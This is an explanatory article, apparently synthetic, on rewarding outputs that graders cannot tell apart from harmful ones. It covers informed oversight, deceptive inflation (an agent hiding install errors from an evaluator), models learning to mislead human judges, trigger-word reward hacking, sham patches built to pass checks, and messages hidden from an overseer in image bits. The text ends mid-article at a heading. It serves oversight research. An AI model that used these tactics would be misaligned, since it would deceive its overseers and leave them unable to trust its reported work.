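# How to reward outputs that a grader cannot tell apart from harmful ones

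## What follows when a grader cannot tell good outputs from harmful ones?

Developers train most language models partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a suite of software tests, another AI, or a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. An output's *true value* is how good it is for the people it serves, whether or not the grader can detect it.

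More careful grading fixes some mismatches between an output's score and its true value. A mismatch is harder to fix when a good output and a harmful one look exactly alike to the grader. For example, two patches for the same security hole may pass the same tests even though only one closes the hole. Both patches must then receive the same reward, and someone has to decide how high it should be. A high reward encourages the harmful patch along with the good one, while a low reward discourages both.

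### How reward training works

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes one cycle of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The trainer picks a batch of prompts and samples a group of attempts at each, say eight or sixteen. The grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that attempt's *advantage*. The algorithm then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch of attempts.

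In Verma's example, a policy answers one maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the right answers each have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the push but not its direction. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and the update would do nothing. This happens often. In one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, seventy percent of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had already written the order to stop the run when it turned out that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

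Other algorithms make much the same comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts at the prompt, and another, proximal policy optimization, that trains a second network to predict the score and uses the prediction as the yardstick. Subtracting a yardstick of this kind does not bias what the policy learns, and the proof is short. Write π(y) for the probability of output y and r(y) for its reward. Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y). Taking a constant b off every reward changes that sum by

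b · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use this step to derive GRPO from older methods. It follows that adding a hundred points to every reward for a prompt makes no difference to the direction of learning. Only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter.

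### The indistinguishable set

An *indistinguishable set* is a set of outputs that the grader cannot tell apart. A harmful output in the same set as good ones is a *subtly bad output*. Let e(y) be everything the grader extracts from output y, such as test results or a reader's impression. The reward r(y) can depend on y only through e(y), so if e(y) = e(y′), then r(y) = r(y′). If the reward is randomized, the odds are the same for both outputs, so their expected rewards are still equal.

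The set always belongs to a particular grader. An expert with a week to spare may separate outputs that a test suite cannot.

The effect of giving a reward c to every output in an indistinguishable set depends on the rewards for the other outputs the policy might have produced. Suppose six of eight attempts at a prompt fall in the set and earn c each, while the other two earn 0.3. With c = 1, the average reward is 0.825, so the six gain probability and the two lose it. With c = 0, the average is 0.075 and the reverse happens. With c = 0.3, all eight rewards equal the average, so the update is zero. If all eight attempts fall in the set, the update is zero whether c is +1 or −9.

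Within the set, c has even less influence. Many training runs include a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best possible policy under such a penalty:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

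where π₀ is the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. For two outputs with the same reward the exponential factors cancel, and π\*(y)/π\*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′). If the reference model writes one subtly bad output for every nine good ones in the set, so does the ideal trained policy, at c = +1 and at c = −9 alike. The reward settles how much probability the whole set receives and leaves the mixture inside it as it was.

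According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recent runs on reasoning tasks omit the KL penalty. Without it, the mixture of outputs can drift. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised policy with one adjustable number per output. For outputs i and j with probabilities π_i and π_j and advantages a_i and a_j, the logarithm of π_i/π_j changes at the rate π_i a_i − π_j a_j. If both outputs are in the same indistinguishable set, they have the same advantage a, and the rate becomes a(π_i − π_j). So as long as the set scores above average, the ratio shifts toward the more likely output, and it shifts faster as the gap between the two probabilities widens.

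Suppose a policy initially gives a sound patch a probability of 50%, a flawed one 10%, and outputs that earn less reward the remaining 40%. Training moves the policy towards the sound patch. If the two patches' starting probabilities were swapped, the same rewards would move it towards the flawed one. (If the two patches score below average, a is negative, and their probabilities become more equal as both fall.) Real networks share weights across outputs, so this example illustrates the pressure from the rewards but doesn't predict the result of a given run.

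*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result for graders that make random errors. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones. If the difference is positive, bad outputs disappear and training converges on the good output that was most probable at the start. If it is zero, the probabilities don't change, and if it is negative, bad outputs replace good ones. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

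The simple version of the model assumes that all bad outputs have the same pass rate, so a grader only slightly better than chance would be enough, given time. If a grader instead catches every kind of flaw except one, good outputs would still pass clearly more often than bad outputs overall, but only as often as outputs with that one kind of flaw. Training would remove the flaws that the grader can detect, but it would not favor good outputs over those with the remaining kind.

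Factors other than the reward therefore determine which outputs in the set the policy ends up producing. The most obvious is the policy's starting habits, as the formulas above show. A model that began by writing patches around the crashing line will probably keep doing so. Outputs that are easy to find also have an advantage, because they appear earlier and more often among the samples, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. Any penalty for length or computing time pushes the same way. Finally, the policy may already have an aim that the grader cannot detect, and pursuing that aim within the set does not lower its reward. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly real training runs push policies into such sets.

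### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2016 and called it the *informed oversight problem*. Saunders restates the set-up in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. Agent A produces an output, agent B assigns it a reward, and training searches for a version of A that receives a high reward. The goal is to arrange B's rewards so that A does its honest best by B's standards. In Christiano's example, A has to write an original critical analysis of some topic and may use a library. B wants no plagiarism, but the library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it while working out the reward. B therefore cannot tell an original analysis from one copied from a well-chosen source.

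In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) give the example of a machine that produces a novel by copying an existing book and applying a simple rewriting scheme. A text search misses the copying, although a person comparing the two books would spot it. They credit Christiano with the observation that some bad actions are "easier to execute than they are to detect". The grader, B, can therefore fail even when it is more intelligent than the machine, A, because B needs to know which of a million books A copied, while A needs only one book to copy from.

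What would B need, if not intelligence? jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a page for the explanatory website Arbital, gives a condition. Pursuing B's reward amounts to pursuing true value if B's estimate is *efficient* relative to A, meaning roughly that A knows nothing that would let it predict which way the estimate is wrong. The condition fails easily, because A may have had thoughts on the way to its output that B never had. The page illustrates this with four cases:

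- A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B values the entries only if some full solution contains them. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's own solutions do not match A's entries, so B cannot tell whether A's lead anywhere.
- A draws pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no secret message in them.
- A outputs a string of bits, and B wants a string that equals O(111x) for some x. Here O is a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is quick to compute and infeasible to run backwards. A can choose an x and compute the string in an instant, while B sees only what looks like noise.
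- The rule is the reverse: strings of the form O(111x) with a short x are bad, and A should simply produce a random string. B cannot tell a random string from a forbidden one.

Taylor and colleagues explain why the cat pictures are hard to grade. The lowest-order bits of an image are close to random, and a message encrypted with a third party's public key also looks random to anyone without the matching private key. A can hide such a message in those bits, and B has no effective way to detect it. B therefore has to give all the cat pictures the same score, which means either leaving clean pictures unrewarded or rewarding the ones with messages.

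A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* pointed out that these cases differ in what A could prove. With the partial Sudoku, A can show the completed grid. With the string that ought to equal O(111x), A can reveal x, and B can check it in one step. Both outputs have a short proof of goodness, so B can simply reward only outputs that come with their proof. For the cat pictures and the forbidden strings, the only short proof is of *badness*, namely the decrypted message or the x behind the string. Only A has that proof, and A would lose reward by revealing it, so B can infer very little from A's silence.

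The commenter expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and thought the real puzzle was how to draw out the negative ones. Software sits awkwardly here. A working exploit is a short proof that a patch is bad, while a proof that a large patch is sound tends to be long or missing. That gives some extra worth to small outputs that a grader can check in full, even if they achieve less. (Researchers have also tried to train policies to explain themselves, with mixed prospects, since the explanation comes from the party with something to hide.)

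### Three reasons a grader fails

The examples so far mix up different failures, and the differences affect what a trainer can do.

Sometimes the grader lacks the observations it would need to tell a good output from a harmful one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system meant to put food in a room, where a camera, a scale and a human observer check the result. The system makes an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Thinking harder about the readings would not expose the fake, because a real sandwich would produce the same ones. Another sensor would help, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors can keep up with a highly capable system.

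In other cases all the evidence is available, but the grader lacks the skill or time to use it. The plagiarised analysis is one such case, because B could in principle read the whole library. More hours, better tools or expert help would shrink the set. It is less clear how much help is enough. *Towards formalizing universality*, a post on whether teams of people and AI systems can oversee other AI systems, proposes a demanding standard, under which an observer should trust the overseer's estimate of any quantity over whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the system under oversight. The standard is strict because training may find rules of thumb that work without anyone understanding why, and an overseer who ignores those rules knows less than the system does.

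Some detection problems are hard for everybody. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no feasible amount of computing can distinguish encrypted bits from random ones, so examining the picture more closely would not help. The grader would have to look at something else, such as how the output was produced. jessicat considers letting B watch A's thought processes, but notes that B must then understand something about how A's mind works.

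### A running example: patches that pass every check

A coding agent receives reports of software defects and submits patches. The grader runs every check it has. With invented but convenient numbers, the possible outputs are these:

| Output | What the grader finds | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patch | Passes every check | +1 |
| Patch with an undetected flaw | Passes every check | −9 |
| Smaller, fully checkable patch | Certainly sound | +0.3 |

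The top two rows form an indistinguishable set. The bottom row is the *fallback output*, safe and less useful. Let p be the share of passing patches that are flawed, leaving the fallback out of the count. The average true value of a passing patch is then

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−9) = 1 − 10p.

At p = 2%, a passing patch is worth 0.8 on average, well above the fallback. At p = 7% it is worth the same as the fallback, and at p = 10% it is worth nothing.

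Work on automatic program repair suggests that such values of p are realistic. The field calls a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests and *correct* if it fixes the defect. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the gap between the two to security properties that functional tests do not check at all, which is another case of the missing-observations failure. In *SecProbe* (2026), a set of 353 security tasks for coding agents, an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. With p = 8%, the formula gives a passing patch a value of 0.2, slightly less than the fallback.

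Weaker checks let through far more flawed patches. A manual audit in *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that 17 of 51 patches that had survived a replay of the original attack broke intended program behavior. In *PatchBench* (2026), 81 patches from a single agent stopped the reported crash but failed stronger validation, and about half of those only guarded the exact path named in the crash report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and found 345 patches that had wrongly counted as passing. Few of these flaws would do nine times as much harm as a sound patch does good, so the figures help estimate p but are little help with the −9.

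Setting the reward at 1 − 10p requires an estimate of p from outside the grader, for instance from an audit, because every patch in question passes the grader's checks. One estimate may not stay accurate, since p depends on the policy as well as the checks and can change during training as the policy drifts within this set of patches. The reward does nothing to steer that drift.

Trainers have several other options:

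- They can assume the worst and set the reward below its expected value, in the extreme at −9, since any passing patch may be the flawed one.
- They can withhold judgement, so that an output the grader cannot assess produces no training signal.
- They can penalise a whole class of outputs that tends to hide flaws, sound members included.
- They can favour outputs that leave few free choices, because a secret message or a planted flaw needs several acceptable alternatives to hide among.
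- They can have the policy choose at random within the set, which takes the choice away from its habits and aims.
- They can pay for a better check that splits the set, and reward the two parts differently.

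## What does ordinary reward training do with such outputs?

In ordinary reward training, the grader scores each output by how good it appears. It has to guess at whatever it cannot see, so training favours outputs that score higher because of those guesses.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics for a person who compares two pieces of an agent's work but sees only part of each. The evaluator sees a log, o, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s that could lie behind it. The evaluator averages the true value G over those possibilities and tends to prefer the log with the higher average. With enough comparisons, a reward model learns

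G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′),

where o is the log that s produces and the sum runs over every s′. All sequences that leave the same log therefore receive the same reward, so they form an indistinguishable set. The reward for the set is the evaluator's own average over it, and training maximises that instead of G.

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA earns another 10 if it works, which happens half the time, and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

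Suppose the drivers appear in the log but CUDA does not. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who finds the two equally likely values this log at −2. A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The evaluator therefore values a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse.

| Agent's plan | True average | Average as it looks to the evaluator |
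|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training picks the last plan. It favors honest logging only if the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained on simulated evaluators, the switch to honest logging happened exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

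The evaluator's guess of 50% might be fair before training, but it is a bad one afterwards, because once the policy always hides errors, every silent log comes from a failed run. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would recognize this, and the two columns of the table would then agree. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

They define two faults. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not, and the *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows

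- *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluator;
- *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its true value is lower.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. Overjustification occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In the CUDA example, suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and that the evaluator is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The best plan is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values the silent log at 1 − 0.9 · 6 = −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training picks that.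 The agent gives up 3.5 points of real value to show that it hid nothing.

At least one of the two faults must appear whenever training goes wrong in this model. Assume that the same events always produce the same log, that the trained policy is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not look optimal. Write J for a policy's true average value, J_obs for its apparent one, and E⁺ and E⁻ for its average over- and underestimation errors. By definition,

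J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is larger, which is called deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is smaller, which is called overjustification. This holds whether or not the policy intends to mislead anyone.

### Correcting for known blind spots

A trainer who knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log can try to infer the true values from the evaluator's feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback may leave what they call an *ambiguity*, the set of all changes to the reward function that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log.

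The CUDA example has such a gap. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, adding 100 points to one and taking 100 from the other changes none of the evaluator's choices. A reward model that happens to learn the wrong version will train the agent to discard errors. In four tests with simulated evaluators, modelling the evaluators' beliefs led to the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case in the table above.

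The correction also relies on a reward model that has access to more information than the evaluator. If both have only the log, knowing the evaluator's beliefs may give a better reward for the set as a whole, but it can't distinguish between the outputs in it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as "the hand grasped the ball", because nobody really holds a probability for every possible sequence of events. Each feature has a weight for how much the evaluator likes it. The true value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the features actually present, while the feedback is the sum of the weights of the features the evaluator believes are present. In the paper's example, taken from a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it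 had grasped a ball when it was only hovering in front of it. A trainer who knew of this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping instead of hovering.

In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. Code reviewers who assume that any patch that passes the tests also fixes the defect would not meet this condition, because their feedback reveals only the combined value of passing and fixing. Lang and Forré also show that an approximate model of the beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one, and they suggest building it from the internal features of a large pretrained model. They present this as a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, so it is unclear how well it would work.

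### Human and AI judges

The best-known evidence from real evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained 7-billion-parameter models and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

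| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the first reward model, people did worse than a coin flip after training. The students spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the result. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests, although those tests were not used in training. The programs also became harder to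 read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness then improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. The original programming reward was especially weak because it used only the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose it to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Evaluators with a day per program would presumably have been harder to fool.

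The models in that study are now several generations old, and AI judges do much of the grading that people used to do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. In one, policies trained against judges that reason step by step produced outputs that also fooled a separate "gold" judge, much as Wen's programs passed unseen tests. In another, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. So a single measurement of a judge's accuracy may be a poor predictor of its accuracy later in training.

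Hard, open-ended work is also difficult to grade. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 18 AI judges decided whether answers met disputed items from grading rubrics. On the harder half of the items, their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%. Training can make grading errors more common. As a policy trained against a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

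If a judge is barely better than guessing and its mistakes are random, training on its verdicts teaches the policy about quality only slowly. If the mistakes consistently reward some trait, such as confident prose, training will teach the policy to produce that trait.

### Random and systematic errors

Researchers can easily check answers to arithmetic problems and programming exercises, so they can introduce errors into a grader on purpose and see how those errors affect training. In these experiments, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

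Errors are *random* if every bad output has the same chance of passing and every good output has the same chance of failing. In Rad and colleagues' model, such errors slow learning but don't change its final result, provided the grader is better than chance. The share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if the grader sometimes rejects good outputs.

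Experiments mostly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when trained on clean rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped. Random errors also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed or when a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

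A *systematic* error depends on something in the output, so a policy can learn to trigger it or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models against it. When the grader rejected right answers in one common format, the models dropped the format and learning was merely late. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage:

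- When the grader accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. With nearly all rewards equal, learning stalled.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. With a sound grader it reached 85.6%.

Gupta and Joshi give these accuracies. The two words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. Models trained on "Certainly" began with the word and then mostly did the sum properly, while those trained on "python" wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues stress that a collapse can happen even if the grader accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

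Wrong answers won out in these runs, even though right answers also earned full reward, because an honest attempt at a sum sometimes fails and earns nothing, while an output with the trigger word earns full reward every time. The damage tracked the size of this advantage multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

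The formulas for single outputs leave out how reliably an approach produces outputs in the indistinguishable set. A policy follows an approach that leads to an output, rather than choosing from a list of finished outputs, and training favours an approach that always produces outputs in that set over one that usually does. Suppose a coding agent's real repairs pass every check 60% of the time, while its sham repairs, written to get around the checks, always pass. Training will push the agent towards sham repairs, even though the grader never scores a passing sham above a passing repair.

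Some natural graders have weaknesses of this kind. Against one AI judge that favored phrases used to open a chain of reasoning, 94% of a policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". But such exploitation does not always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies mistakes that came with a real set of programming tests, instead of planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. Apparently the policy did not learn a reliable way to produce such code.

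The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks, where hidden flaws would matter most.

### When a grading error does no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong rewards slow a policy's progress towards true value. It studies policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact updates. Each output's influence on training depends on its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the same grading error can have very different effects on different policies.

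| Grading error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Top reward for a bad output | Harmful: the policy may settle on it |
| Middling reward for a bad output that starts out more common than the best one | Harmful: the policy may stall there |
| Wrong reward that is still below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| Wrong reward for an output that starts out rare | Harmless for a limited time |
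| Low reward for a mediocre output that starts out more common than the best one | Can be helpful: the policy moves past it |

Surprisingly, giving a mediocre output the lowest reward can help training. Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at the start, its probability grows first. The average reward rises with it, updates shrink, and the policy can keep producing the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time before it finds the best one. Scoring the mediocre output at −1 prevents this delay. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving half the reward for meeting it could leave the model satisfying only that one, while giving a reward only for meeting both let it learn both.

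The fallback output in the patch example, a small repair, is mediocre in this sense. If a policy already writes many small repairs and few complete patches, an accurate reward of 0.3 for small repairs could keep it writing mostly small repairs. Lowering that reward would push it towards complete patches, including flawed ones that pass every check.

The other important case is an indistinguishable set in which bad outputs start out rare. Here Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee. Compare a policy trained on the faulty reward with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on some set Z of outputs. The policies' output distributions stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

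2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest grading error and B the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an output in the model. With Δ = 2, the largest error their scale allows, and B = 1, keeping the distance under 1% for one unit of time requires Z to start below about 5 in ten million. For each further unit, Z has to start about 22,000 times rarer. The guarantee is very cautious, and most policies would drift far more slowly. Still, it expires.

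The coding agent from above shows what can happen later. Suppose 99% of its attempts are real repairs, which pass 60% of the time, and 1% are shams, which always pass. In an idealised policy with one adjustable number per approach, plain policy gradient increases the share of shams, x, at the rate 0.8 · x²(1 − x)². Shams take about 135 units of time to reach half of all attempts, or about 1,270 if they start at 0.1%. An audit halfway through could be misleading, because when shams start at 1%, their share takes nearly half of the 135 units to reach even 2%.

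If shams pass no more reliably than real repairs, training favours whichever approach is already more common, so a rare flaw tends to become rarer. A trainer then loses little by giving the whole set a high reward. A low reward would suppress the good outputs along with a few bad ones that were already becoming rarer.

Real training differs from both calculations. With eight attempts per prompt, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 1,250 prompts, so a short run may never reinforce it, while a long one almost certainly will. Outputs also share features inside the model. In Shang and colleagues' equations, reinforcing one output makes similar outputs more probable, so rewarding sound patches may also make flawed ones more probable if the model represents them in a similar way.

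It is hard to tell in advance which grading errors will matter. Shang and colleagues built a measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores some of the errors that are harmless under their theory, and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4.

Their guarantee also concerns how far a policy's probabilities move, and it uses a scale on which no output is worth less than −1. Suppose one passing patch in a thousand has a flaw. If the flaw lowers that patch's value by 9 points, the average value of a passing patch falls from 1 to 0.99. If the flaw lowers it by 10,000 points, the average falls to about −9, even if flawed patches become no more common.

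## How low should the reward be when an output might be harmful?

A trainer could set the reward for an indistinguishable set at the average true value of its outputs. The trainer has to estimate that average, and the estimate may be too high. *Pessimism* means setting the reward below the estimate to allow for this.

Most of the theory comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of past decisions and cannot try new actions. Hospital records, a typical source, show how patients fared under the treatments they received, and researchers may not give a patient an unusual treatment just to fill a gap in the data. The policy therefore has to estimate the value of actions it cannot test, much as a grader has to score a patch that passes every check but might still be harmful.

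### Why the chosen action disappoints

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, each of which gets a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action gets a reward of 1 with 99% probability, and each of the others with 1% probability. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

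A learner that picks the action with the best average will almost always pick a bad one. About ten of the 999 bad actions will have paid out on their only trial, which gives them an average of 1, while the good action averages about 0.99. The chance that no bad action paid out is about 4 in 100,000. Another million trials of the good action would not help, because its average would still be about 0.99.

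Each of these averages is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours actions whose rewards happen to be overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this link between the learner's choice and the errors in its estimates a *spurious correlation*. If the learner chose an action without looking at the data, the errors would cancel out over many repetitions. They tend to be largest for the actions with the fewest trials, so choosing the highest average can favour actions the learner has rarely tried.

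Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that shows why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Write f(x) for the true value of option x, f̂(x) for its estimate and x\* for the best option. A learner that picks the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }.

The first part is small if one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Buckman and colleagues expect real tasks to resemble their example, because most possible policies are bad and the data contain little about any of them.

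### What subtracting uncertainty guarantees

A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each action's average and picks the action with the highest result. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the margin √(2 ln(k/δ)/n) for an action with n trials out of k possible actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true values lie within these margins of their averages. For δ = 5%, the margin of the good action in the example is about 0.045, so its lower bound is 0.945. The margin of an action with one trial is 4.45, so even a lucky one has a lower bound of −3.45, and the learner picks the good action.

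Xiao and colleagues also give a one-line proof that this works in general. Let a be the best action, i the one the learner picks, μ the true values, b the margins and L the lower bounds. If every true value lies within its margin, then

μ(a) − μ(i) ≤ μ(a) − L(i) ≤ μ(a) − L(a) ≤ 2b(a).

The first step holds because the true value of i is no lower than its lower bound, and the second because i has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the lower bound of a is at most two margins below its true value. The loss is therefore limited by the margin of the best action alone. In the example, the loss is at most 0.09, and with a million poorly documented actions this limit would rise only slightly, because of the logarithm.

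Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, subtracts an uncertainty term Γ, picks the best action and then moves one step back. With high probability, the resulting policy loses at most

2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the task and the average is over the situations s and actions a that the *best* policy would encounter. Gaps in the data elsewhere do not matter. In the linear setting that Jin and colleagues study in detail, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded runs if those runs cover the best policy's path well, and no other method can do much better.

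The drawback of this guarantee is that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly documented actions even when they are valuable, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A learner that can still collect data usually adds a bonus for uncertainty instead, because trying an unknown action will show how good it is.

### Conservative Q-learning

Counting trials is impossible when almost every situation is new, as it is for a neural network that looks at images or text. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning, which does not need counts. A Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. Ordinary training updates these estimates partly by using the Q-function's estimates for actions that are not in the data. Some of those estimates are far too high,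 and the policy learns to favor the overestimated actions.

Kumar and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

α · (average Q-value of the actions the policy favours − average Q-value of the actions in the data).

Making this term smaller lowers the estimates for actions that the policy tends to choose but that are missing from the data. The rest of the loss still fits the recorded outcomes, so it mostly "anchors" the estimates for actions in the data, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. On many benchmarks, the method got two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

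Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for actions unlike those in the training data. This is reasonable when unfamiliar actions are the dangerous ones, but a flawed patch may look just like the patches in the data.

### Learning from comparisons

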